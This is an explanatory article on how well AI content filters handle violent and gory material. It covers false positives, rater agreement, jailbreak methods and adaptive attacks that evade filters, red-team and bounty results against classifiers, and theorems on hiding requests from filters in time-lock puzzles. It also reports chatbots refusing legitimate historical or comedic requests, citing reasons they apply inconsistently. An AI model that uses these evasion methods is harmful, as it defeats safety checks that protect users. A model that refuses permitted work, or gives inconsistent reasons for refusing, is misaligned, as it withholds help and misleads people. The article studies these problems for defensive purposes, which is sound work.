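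Some of these flags may be correct under OpenAI's definition of violence, which makes no exception for history. A page about a fatal car crash could fit that definition, but a developer who automatically blocks flagged pages would be wrong to block it. The pages were also long, typically around 19,000 characters, and one violent passage may have been enough to flag a whole page. Checking one paragraph at a time would leave more of the page readable.

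Dai and colleagues also asked chatbots to repeat the pages, which tests refusal training as well as filters. GPT-5 refused only 1.2% of them, but its refusals could be erratic. In August 2025 it refused to repeat the page on capital punishment in Indonesia, citing graphic descriptions of violence, but repeated the general page on capital punishment and the one on the United States. The Indonesian page may well be more graphic, but Dai and colleagues warn against trusting a model's stated reasons, because the model often gave the same reason inconsistently.

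Evidence about medicine comes mostly from conversations rather than pictures of wounds. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, ran three filters on 258 transcripts of counselling sessions. OpenAI's filter flagged 2% of the material as unsafe and ShieldGemma flagged 1%. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%, but about nine in ten of those flags were for "specialized advice", a category that covers medical, legal and financial guidance. Therapists normally give advice as part of their job. Llama Guard's flags had little to do with violence, and a developer could avoid most of them by switching that category off.

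Against the researchers' own labels for the transcripts, OpenAI's filter caught 9% of the harmful material and ShieldGemma caught 3%, so low flagging rates don't show that the filters understood therapy. Llama Guard 3 caught 34%, but it also flagged so much acceptable material that it scored 0.51 on a measure that weights misses and false alarms equally, where guessing scores 0.50. These figures cover every kind of harm, from harassment to self-harm, so they don't show how much of the violent material the filters caught.

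Filters seem to handle fiction worse than encyclopedia text. In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT summaries of real television episodes, asked for scripts, and recorded what OpenAI's moderation flagged. According to Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity*, ChatGPT declined to write a script from a *Game of Thrones* summary and displayed a red warning about its usage policies.

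Moderation flagged about 18% of the generated scripts and 69% of 81 real scripts from the same shows, according to Times News (2024). The flags covered sex and other subjects as well as violence, but crime shows, fantasy shows and shows with higher age ratings were more likely to get them. Some shows rated PG, which broadcasters consider suitable for most children with a parent's guidance, also had flagged summaries (*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, 2024).

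The gap between 18% and 69% has at least two likely causes. ChatGPT may have toned down the violence as it wrote, leaving less for the filter to flag. Real scripts are also likely to be longer, which gives a filter more chances to flag something. Either way, 69% is a very high rate for material that television companies had chosen to broadcast.

OpenAI has since replaced the moderation model that Mahomed and colleagues used, so the rate today could be quite different. But in 2025 the newer model still flagged Wikipedia's descriptions of police shows and violent films.

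Writers have also complained about overly strict filters. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), a study of comedians who tried writing with chatbots, one participant said a chatbot wouldn't produce dark material because it seemed to treat the request as a sign of suicidal thoughts. Another argued that writers moderate themselves and can discard what they don't like. That is a good argument for looser filters on a tool for professional writers, but it is weaker for a chatbot that teenagers can also use.

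### When people disagree about violence

All these recall and false-positive rates depend on someone's judgment of which items are violent, and even capable models sometimes classify the same item differently. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for text moderation, includes an antisemitic joke about the Holocaust. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled it as graphic violence, among other things, but GPT-5 did not. Both answers are defensible, since the joke refers to mass murder but may not describe anyone's injuries.

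Researchers usually measure agreement between people with a number called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the study of generated pictures, kappa was 0.85 for violence, which is high, but only 0.61 for hate speech. In the therapy study, two researchers labelled the same 25 transcripts for all kinds of harm and reached 0.64. They needed to discuss the criteria at greater length before dividing up the remaining transcripts.

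Even a kappa of 0.85 limits what a test can show. Suppose two people sort pictures into violent and non-violent, and each calls a share p of them violent. If they chose at random, they would disagree on a share 2p(1 − p) of the pictures. With a kappa of κ, they disagree on (1 − κ) times as many. In half of those disagreements, the second person sees violence and the first doesn't. If the second person's labels count as the truth, the first person's miss rate is therefore

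miss rate = (1 − κ)p(1 − p) / p = (1 − κ)(1 − p)

About 34% of the rated pictures were violent, so with κ = 0.85 the miss rate is 0.15 × 0.66, or about 10%. A careful person working as a filter would therefore catch only about 90% of violent pictures. In normal use, where violent pictures are rare, 1 − p is close to 1, and the miss rate would rise to about 15% if κ stayed the same. With the therapy study's κ of 0.64, it would be about 36%.

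This is only a rough guide to the picture study, because its raters used a four-point scale instead of two categories, and the researchers averaged at least four ratings per picture, which gives a steadier standard than one person's opinion. Still, it helps separate real failures from disputes over labels. OpenAI's moderation tool had a recall of 68.6%, far below 90%, so disagreement among raters can't account for most of its misses. But in OpenAI's Sora 2 test, the gap between 95.10% for violence and 95.52% for political persuasion is too small to mean anything if the labels are even slightly uncertain. A panel of viewers might also have judged some cases differently from OpenAI's own grading and reached a noticeably different recall.

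Changing what counts as harmful can affect test results more than changing the filter. When the Greek researchers stopped counting mild pictures as violent, the recall of OpenAI's tool rose by almost ten percentage points, to 78.3%, although the tool and the pictures were the same. A similar choice affects the results for Qwen3Guard, which labels some texts "controversial". Its recall on requests in all categories is 94.9% if those texts count as harmful and 82.3% if they count as acceptable.

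The high agreement on violence may slightly overstate how consistently people judge it. All eight raters came from the same cultural background, and people from elsewhere might have disagreed with them more. They also judged how much violence a picture showed, which is easier than judging whether it is too graphic for a particular use. OpenAI's rule depends on whether gore is "extreme" and whether the context excuses it. The raters didn't know who wanted the pictures or why, so their results don't show whether they would agree on giving a medical student a picture of an autopsy.

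Adding more raters would not settle such cases, because the disagreement is partly about values. Researchers can keep this disagreement out of the main result by reporting recall separately for the pictures that every rater called extreme. Missing a tenth of those would be a serious fault by anyone's standard, whereas the same miss rate on disputed pictures might only mean that the filter's threshold is close to that of the more tolerant raters.

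## Tests against people trying to get past the filters

A filter's recall is an average over a particular set of test items, so it predicts the filter's later performance only if later requests resemble those items. They no longer do once someone starts looking for requests the filter misses.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests for gore a day and its filter blocks 95% of them. One user finds a wording that always gets through and posts it online, and the next day 300 of the 1,000 requests use it. The unchanged filter blocks 95% of the other 700, which is 665, and none of the 300, so its recall drops from 95% to 66.5%.

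An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing what the filter blocks, which can greatly shorten the search. Tests that use a fixed list of known attacks miss this effect. Suppose a request gets through only if ten features of its wording, each with two options, are all right. There are 1,024 combinations, so someone trying them blindly would need about 512 attempts on average, while someone who could see whether each change had helped would need about ten. Attackers learn less than that from real filters, and they learn less from a plain refusal than from a score.

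Attackers may disguise the wording of a request, present it as fiction, or spread it over several messages so that no single one looks bad.

### Ten attacks and six filters

Researchers often test jailbreaks on a model without the filters a company would add. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested models and filters together. They merged five existing test sets, removed near-duplicates and kept 417 harmful text requests in ten categories, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. They ran ten published attack methods against seven language models, though not every method on every model, and used six filters to check the prompts and answers. GPT-4 judged whether each answer fulfilled the harmful request.

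The table shows three of the attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o. An attempt got past a filter if the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the answer. The last column is for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that the researchers used as a filter.

| Attack | Worked with no filter | Got past OpenAI moderation | Got past Llama Guard | Got past o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised wording | 71% | 41% | 13% | 2% |
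| Fictional framing | 5% | 26% | 13% | 0% |
| Spread over several turns | 43% | 23% | 4% | 1% |

An attempt that gets past a filter succeeds only if the AI model also gives a harmful answer. OpenAI's moderation model let through 26% of the attempts with fictional framing, but only 5% of all such attempts had produced a harmful answer. The success rate with a filter can't exceed either the share of attempts that the filter lets through or the share that produced a harmful answer. For disguised wording, it therefore fell from 71% without a filter to at most 41% with OpenAI's moderation model and at most 2% with o3.

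Checking both prompts and answers helped. OpenAI's moderation model flagged only 10% of the disguised prompts but 59% of the answers to them. When requests were spread over several turns, it flagged 76% of the prompts but only 10% of the answers. Since 43% of these attempts produced a harmful answer, the moderation model must have missed at least three quarters of the harmful answers. Xin and colleagues write that the harmful output at the end of such a conversation remains detectable. That may be true for o3, which flagged 39% of the answers.

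Xin and colleagues' main finding is that nearly every attack could be detected by at least one of the six filters. But one of the six, PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless request, so the finding is less impressive than it sounds. The next table gives the filters' results on requests without a jailbreak.

| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% |
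| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

The harmless requests were deliberately similar to the harmful ones. Filters wrongly flagged some of them, including requests for a poem about the Holocaust and for an account of how the Columbine school killers planned their attack. Ordinary users would see far fewer wrongful blocks than these rates suggest, but a historian of violence might not. Physical harm accounted for 14.3% of the wrongly flagged requests, the largest share of the ten categories. The study gives no separate success rate for attacks that sought violent content.

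The o3 filter was also slow. It took about seven seconds per conversation, compared with 0.03 seconds for Llama Guard, and cost about one cent. A few of the published figures can't be right. For example, one attack on GPT-4o reportedly got past OpenAI's moderation model 39% of the time, but the model flagged 76% of the attack's prompts, so at most 24% could have got past. Because of such errors, small differences between the filters deserve little weight.

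### The same attack, allowed to adapt

All those attacks were designed without the filters in mind. Xin and colleagues also ran a smaller test with an automated attack in which one language model writes a request, reads the reply and revises the request. The standard version stopped as soon as GPT-4 judged the answer fully harmful. The adaptive version kept going until the answer had also passed OpenAI's moderation model.

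With no filter, the attack worked 97.6% of the time. With the filter in place, the standard version, which ignored the filter, worked 28.4% of the time, and the adaptive version, which took it into account, worked 88.3% of the time. The filter therefore stopped about 71% of otherwise successful standard attacks, but less than 10% of adaptive ones.

The adaptive version needed 3.42 rounds of revision on average instead of 2.03, an increase of 68%. Xin and colleagues conclude that filters meaningfully increase the effort needed for jailbreaking, but an extra round or two is very little work for a computer program. It might matter more to a person typing by hand.

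This was a hard test for a filter. Most attacks worked on the small Mistral model behind it, and OpenAI's moderation model had missed 23% of harmful requests even when they were undisguised. Xin and colleagues didn't try an adaptive attack on o3 or Llama Guard, and the results might have been quite different. Still, OpenAI's first fix for Mindgard's gore prompt seems to have had the same weakness, since small changes to the wording got round it.

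### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tries to get past the full protections on commercial products, often with the companies' help. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute reported finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a range of forbidden requests, for every system it tested.

Finding a jailbreak can take much longer than it used to. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public jailbreak on one system. Jailbreaking another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute describes this as a 40-fold difference in effort.

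The comparison covers only two systems and one subject, biological misuse, which companies defend more heavily than almost anything else, so it does not show a general trend. The institute reports much more limited progress elsewhere, and says jailbreaks for other kinds of request are often much easier to find. Some protective layers, such as extra monitoring models, cover only one subject.

More capable models weren't reliably safer either. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters most. It also suggests that models may be easier to defend on subjects with few harmless uses. Descriptions of violence have many such uses, so they may be harder to filter.

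Testers at the UK AI Security Institute have continued to get past filters in 2026. They needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article, gives the same figure. OpenAI then updated its protections, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version worked. Six hours is close to the seven hours in the earlier test, but the tests covered different subjects, so comparing them reveals little about whether defences are improving. In February, the institute also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

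These times probably understate how long an outsider would need. In its work on biological misuse, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the private reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so that testers could probe the others separately. But once someone has found a jailbreak, anyone who gets a copy can use it in minutes, until the company blocks it.

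For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically recombines known jailbreak techniques and used it on four leading models. It then estimated what an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find a method that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Finding an attack that worked in every subject tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

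The tests covered weapons and hacking, so the prices don't apply to gore. The gap between companies is more useful, because it supports the institute's view that effort matters most. A high price also applies only to the attacks in the toolkit. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 says the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours.

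OpenAI reports that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's own set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't show how long an expert would need to find a new jailbreak.

### Filters that held for thousands of hours

The best evidence that filters can withstand determined attackers comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and forbid. A language model without safety training then writes many examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers. The team translates and paraphrases these, rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, and has a model invent new attacks.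 It trains one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. If someone discovers a new kind of attack, the team can change the rules and generate new examples.

The output classifier doesn't wait for the finished answer. After each token it estimates

p(harmful | t₁, …, tₖ)

where t₁ to tₖ are the tokens so far and "harmful" refers to the complete answer. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software stops the answer there. This avoids the delay in OpenAI's moderation of streamed text.

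Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use a single jailbreak to get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic's research summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying and none succeeded. By the stricter of two standards, nobody got more than six answers. One apparent winner benefited from a fault in the surrounding software, which sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

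A revised version was less strict and needed less computing power. On 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% without filters to 4.4%. Compared with using no filters, it raised refusals in normal use by 0.38 percentage points and computing power by 23.7%. Anthropic then invited the public to attack it for a week. For the first five days, nobody got answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons. On the last two, four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. By then, 339 people had spent about 3,700 hours trying.

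Anthropic had made the challenge easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, and the company didn't change the filters during the week. In normal operation, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the filters.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which reads the model's answer together with the request. It does this because attackers had learned to break a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or to have the model disguise its answer to look innocent on its own.

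To save money, a much cheaper check called a probe runs first. While Claude writes, it computes thousands of internal numbers for each token, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them. It averages the result over recent tokens, so that a single odd word doesn't trigger a block. About 5.5% of traffic looks suspicious enough to go on to the larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

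z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

The combination works well because the probe and the classifier each catch some attacks that the other misses. Their scores were less closely correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four versions of the system. They recorded a serious weakness whenever a single attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

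| System | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. It looks nearly four times as robust as the older filters, but the counts are small. At the older filters' rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a one-in-nine chance of finding one or none. The improvement is probably real, but this test alone doesn't establish it.

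The paid testers found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version in 569,000 attempts. According to a footnote in the paper, expert testers outside the paid programme did find some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Extra computing and wrongful refusals both fell sharply. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1% and reports a wrongful refusal rate 87% lower than the original system's (0.05%, down from 0.38%). The drop is only about a third when compared with the older filters in the table, which refused 0.073% of traffic.

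A low overall refusal rate can also hide a high rate for a few people. If one conversation in 1,000 came from a chemist or biologist doing legitimate work near the forbidden area, refusing 0.05% of all traffic could mean refusing half of those conversations. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

### From weapons to gore

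Anthropic's results show that a filter added to a finished model can be hard to beat. A company could use the same method for graphic violence by writing rules about gore and generating examples, but it would probably get worse results.

One is the standard of success. Anthropic worries about someone who needs correct answers to many questions in a row, so it counts an attack as universal only if it works on nearly all of them. With gore, one picture is a failure. In the public challenge, 339 people got past the first question and only four got past the eighth. By the standard that news stories apply to ChatGPT's pictures, the filters failed 339 times. (That isn't a success rate, because Anthropic may have counted only people who passed the first question as participants.)

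Jailbreaks can also make a model less competent, which protects against weapons but hardly at all against gore. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. A picture of a corpse can still be revolting if it is badly drawn, whereas unreliable instructions for poisoning someone may not work. Even for weapons, this protection may not last. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers, and reached the conclusion in its title.

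The biggest difference is that the right response to a request for gore often depends on the user's purpose, which the user can misstate. Hardly anyone needs instructions for making nerve gas, so a company can refuse all requests for them. More training examples won't fully solve the problem with gore, because a jailbreak that poses as a scene from a horror film can be identical to a real screenwriter's request.

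An attacker can ask for violent text in code and decode it later, but a picture has to look gory to the person who wanted it, so a disguise that hides the blood from an output filter will usually hide it from the viewer too. This is a reason to expect output filters to work better on pictures than on text, at least for gore that no context would excuse.

A company could test an image generator's filters with a challenge like Anthropic's. It would pay people for each picture that independent raters judged extreme and without legitimate purpose, and record how long each success took. It would also need to send the same filters thousands of requests from surgeons, history teachers and crime novelists to measure how often they wrongly block legitimate work.

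## Whether a filter can be proved to work

If a company challenged people to get past its filter and nobody succeeded, it would know that the filter had withstood those people for that long, but not whether some untried request would get through. Critics who say that filters can never be rigorous usually want proof that no such request exists. Such a proof is possible for some filters and impossible for others, with weaker kinds of proof available in between.

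### What "rigorous" can mean

The most demanding standard is a worst-case guarantee, a proof that no input of a stated kind gets past the filter. Very simple filters can meet it. For example, a program that blocks exact copies of listed files will always block them, as anyone can confirm by reading its code. A service could also promise to show only pictures that its staff had already approved. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) discusses pre-approved lists for language models and points out that they make the model much less useful.

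A more modest guarantee covers small changes to an input. Suppose a filter's score is a weighted sum of the numbers that make up a picture, and the picture scores m above the threshold. Let L be the length of the list of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), and measure the size of a change to the picture in the same way. The filter will still block the picture after any change smaller than

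m / L

With m = 0.3 and L = 2, for example, any change smaller than 0.15 leaves the picture blocked. Real image filters are neural networks, but the same formula works if someone can prove that the score never changes by more than L for each unit of change in the picture. This guarantee protects against a user who slightly adjusts the pixels of a blocked picture. It doesn't protect against a new gory picture, which will usually be far from any blocked one, and it doesn't show that the filter was right about the original.

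A statistical bound covers a whole population of requests but makes no promise about any single one. Suppose testers draw n requests at random and the product handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n independent tests without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Three hundred clean tests give a bound of 1%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. For the 39 or so extremism prompts on which OpenAI's new image models never failed, the bound is nearly 8%.

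Much tighter bounds are practical. To show that fewer than one in a million ordinary pictures breaks the rules, a company would need to check about three million and find no violations. At five seconds a picture, this would take about 4,200 hours, or two years' work for one person. But if the system produces 4 billion pictures a week, a rate of one in a million would still allow up to 4,000 violating pictures a week.

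The bound holds only for inputs like those tested, so three million ordinary requests provide no evidence about someone searching for a jailbreak. The tests also have to be independent. Sending 3,000 rewordings of the same request is closer to running one test than 3,000. And the sample has to be fresh. If a company fixes every failure and reruns the same prompts, a clean second run doesn't support the bound, because the company has tuned the product to those prompts.

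### Cat and mouse

Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in evaluating AI models, told the BBC that companies face a "mountainous" task and "a game of cat and mouse", according to MyJoyOnline. Methods for getting around protections improve as the protections do. Chowdhury also argued that models don't understand intent or context, and a gore filter would have to judge both.

Small changes to Mindgard's prompt defeated OpenAI's first fix for it, which fits this pattern. But past contests between attackers and filters don't prove anything about future ones, and each round can be much harder for the attacker than the last, as happened with Anthropic's filters for weapons questions.

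Some people who discussed Mindgard's pictures online in June argued on technical grounds that some wording will always be able to override a company's instructions to a language model. A well-written database program keeps its commands separate from the user's data, so nothing a user types into a name field can become a command. With a language model, the software joins the company's instructions and the user's text into one sequence of tokens, and every later step is arithmetic on numbers that depend on both.

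Others replied that this describes how current models work, and that model designs keep changing. Engineers could give each token a label that records who wrote it and that no user can alter, then train the model to treat anything with a user's label as data. Training can make a network extremely reliable at distinguishing two things, though high reliability isn't a proof. Nobody has proved that the critics' claim holds for every possible architecture, and doing so would be very hard.

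Another commenter asked whether "unfixable" only meant that the chance of failure is never exactly zero. That may well be true of any program that draws its tokens at random, but a one-in-a-trillion chance of failure hardly matters.

The database argument also applies less well to filters than to the generating model. An image classifier returns a score and has no instructions for a user to override. It can still score a gory picture too low, but that is an ordinary error. The argument applies better to filters that are language models and read the user's text, such as OpenAI's safety reasoning model.

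### Coded and split-up answers

Glukhov and colleagues tried to replace such intuitions with mathematics. They describe a filter as a function:

f(x) = x if x is in P, and a refusal otherwise

A filter can easily check whether a text is permissible if the rule is about form, such as a list of banned words. Glukhov and colleagues argue that no filter can always apply a rule about meaning correctly.

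Glukhov and colleagues begin with requests and answers that contain computer programs. According to Rice's theorem, no procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has some particular behaviour, so no filter can recognise every piece of malicious code. They acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Pictures aren't programs, so the theorem matters for gore mainly when the real request is the output of a calculation in the prompt. A prompt filter may be unable to find that output without running the calculation.

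Their second argument also works for texts of limited length. Suppose a model can give only four answers, A, B, C and D, and only D is forbidden. A user tells the model to swap A and D, so an A now means D to that user. A filter that checks only the answer can't tell this A from an ordinary one. Other users might have swapped B or C with D. If the filter has to block everything that could mean D to somebody, it must block all four answers. The general proof uses the same reasoning to show that the filter must permit everything or nothing.

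The proof assumes that the model can carry out any such exchange correctly. Glukhov and colleagues noted in 2023 that language models often made mistakes with this kind of task, although attached tools could help. The proof also assumes that the filter doesn't know about the exchange. A filter that reads the request together with the answer has a better chance of working, which is partly why Anthropic's newer filters read both.

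Glukhov and colleagues' last argument is that users can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful. Their example is ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Each of its parts can be innocent, so no filter that checks one conversation at a time can stop this without also blocking the innocent uses of each part. The researchers recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, where engineers routinely limit damage they can't rule out, for example by controlling who gets access and monitoring users.

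### Requests that a weaker filter can't recognise

In the argument about coded answers, the user and the model share a code that the filter lacks. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a result that needs no shared secret. The team, which includes the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, published a revised version as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). Their setting has four parts:

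- The model is powerful, and some prompts make it produce harmful output.
- Innocent prompts come from a program that imitates honest users and has a great many prompts to choose from.
- The filter checks each prompt before the model receives it. Its makers could experiment with the model beforehand, but the filter can't inspect the model's internal numbers. It must accept nearly all innocent prompts, which rules out blocking everything.
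- The attacker writes harmful prompts that are meant to look innocent.

The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers invented in the 1990s to send messages "to the future". These puzzles are quick to make but take a set number of steps to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The original version uses repeated squaring. For example, the solver might start with 3 and repeatedly square the number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The results are 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and so on, and the tenth is 4. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can get there faster. Ten squarings raise 3 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The remainders repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 powers, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so 3⁴ gives the same answer after only two squarings. If 77 is replaced by a number hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how to find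 its two factors in a reasonable time, so only the puzzle's maker can use this shortcut.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. The attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle that takes t steps to open. To any program that runs for much less time, the locked request looks like random digits.
2. Writing an innocent prompt involves many random choices, such as which of two equally good words to use. The attacker lets the locked request settle those choices, so the result reads like an innocent prompt.
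3. The model recovers the digits from the prompt, spends t steps opening the puzzle, and carries out the request.
4. If a fast filter could tell these prompts from innocent ones, anyone could use it to tell the puzzle from random digits without spending t steps. The assumption about puzzles rules this out, so no such filter exists.

In the terms used for measuring filters, this means

recall ≤ false-positive rate + a very small number

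A fast filter that blocks 1% of innocent prompts will block only about 1% of the attacker's prompts. More training data won't help, because the filter lacks computing time.

The theorem applies only to filters much weaker than the model. In the formal version, the filter must run in well under tᵋ steps, for some fixed ε (epsilon) below 1. If ε were one half and t were a trillion, the theorem would cover filters limited to about a million steps, but not a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power. Ball and colleagues conclude that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability, but this goes well beyond what they proved.

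The theorem also depends on a specially built model. For any source of innocent prompts, there is some model that defeats every fast filter, because it is designed to look for locked requests and open them. Ball and colleagues did not prove that ChatGPT or any other product behaves this way. They concede that their model is contrived, but warn that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, for example, a thief used a seemingly far-fetched flaw in programs on the Ethereum network to steal more than $60 million.

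The special model matters more to a regulator than to OpenAI. A regulator that wants one filter to work on every company's model, without inspecting any of them, can't have one if time-lock puzzles exist and the filter is much weaker than the models. OpenAI trains both its models and its filters, so it only needs a filter that works on the models it has, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

Ball and colleagues also prove that even a filter more powerful than the model can fail if the model cooperates with the attacker and the two share a secret key or the model has a public one. They extend their theorem to filters that edit prompts instead of rejecting them. The locked request can survive the same kinds of edits as a watermark, a hidden signal that shows which model wrote a text. No known watermark survives every edit, so the theorem might not apply to a filter that thoroughly rewrote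 each prompt.

### Harm that appears only later

An output filter can examine the answer as well as the prompt. Ball and colleagues still found a setting in which it fails, even when it has more computing power than the model. They measure harm by what eventually happens in the world, which may take far longer to find out than the filter can run. They construct a model and a measure of harm for which no efficient filter can tell the model's harmful answers from safe ones, because the harm is hidden in a time-lock puzzle that only later events open.

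Their everyday example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of customers. A reader might notice nothing wrong, and the harm would show only after the company had followed the plan for years.

Ball and colleagues' theorem is about outputs whose harm is hard to judge. If it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful, they write in the same passage, then "output filters are trivial to construct".

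### Does the new result on hard problems matter?

All of these theorems depend on unproved assumptions. The prompt-filter theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist too. *On Sequential Functions and Fine-Grained Cryptography*, by Guan and Montgomery, found a technical separation between one-way functions and the step-by-step functions behind time-lock puzzles, so it makes sense to treat these as separate assumptions. Nobody has proved that repeated squaring has no general shortcut, and the main evidence that it has none is decades of failed attempts to find one.

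A large quantum computer could break the squaring puzzle by finding the two factors. Cryptographers have proposed other puzzles that might resist it, but Ball and colleagues' full proof uses the squaring puzzle, and they leave extending it to other puzzles for future work.

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a famous assumption of a similar kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from three-part conditions can be true. According to the hypothesis, every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, where n is the number of variables and c is some constant above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the main part of the new method's running time as

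2 to the power O(n × log log n / √log n)

where O hides a constant factor. For very large n, this is smaller than 2ᶜⁿ for any c. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes the hypothesis.

The refutation doesn't affect the filter theorems, because they don't assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The new method could still matter if it solved time-lock puzzles quickly, but it almost certainly doesn't. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for other hard problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same should be true of time-lock puzzles. Writing t squarings as a logical formula takes far more than t variables, and the method's running time grows almost exponentially with the number of variables, whereas solving the puzzle directly takes only t squarings.

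The improvement is also tiny at realistic sizes. If logarithms are base 2 and the hidden constant is ignored, the factor log log n / √log n is about 1.04 for 2,048 variables, which is no improvement. It falls to one half only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the method will never beat the standard software for such problems.

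A proof that P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. One-way functions could not then exist, and the theorems that depend on them would no longer apply. The question was still open on December 3, 2026, and Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. If the theorems' assumptions failed, companies would still have no proof that their filters work, although one argument that such a proof is impossible would be gone.

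### What the theorems mean for gore

Gore falls mostly under Ball and colleagues' exception because a gory picture has to look gory to its viewer. Unlike the business plan, which causes harm years later, a picture of a mutilated body does most of its harm as soon as someone sees it.

The prompt-filter theorem matters much less for the same reason. Suppose a user hid a request for gore from ChatGPT's prompt filters and the language model decoded it. To get a picture, the model would still have to describe the scene to the image generator, and OpenAI could check that description. If the description was also disguised, the gore would be visible in the finished picture, which OpenAI could check too.

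In principle, a company could have people look at every picture before releasing it. OpenAI's users make about 570 million pictures a day. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each could check 5,760 in an eight-hour shift, so OpenAI would need about 100,000 reviewers on duty every day, and many of them would see horrible things. This would be slow, expensive and cruel, but it isn't mathematically impossible. The hard part of catching plainly gory pictures is building a program that judges them as well as a person does.

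Filters still miss some graphic violence in tests. An image classifier can also change its verdict after pixel changes too small for a person to notice. A guarantee that such changes won't alter the verdict would help, especially with pictures that users upload. It would help less with generated pictures, because an attacker usually has to influence the pixels indirectly, through words.

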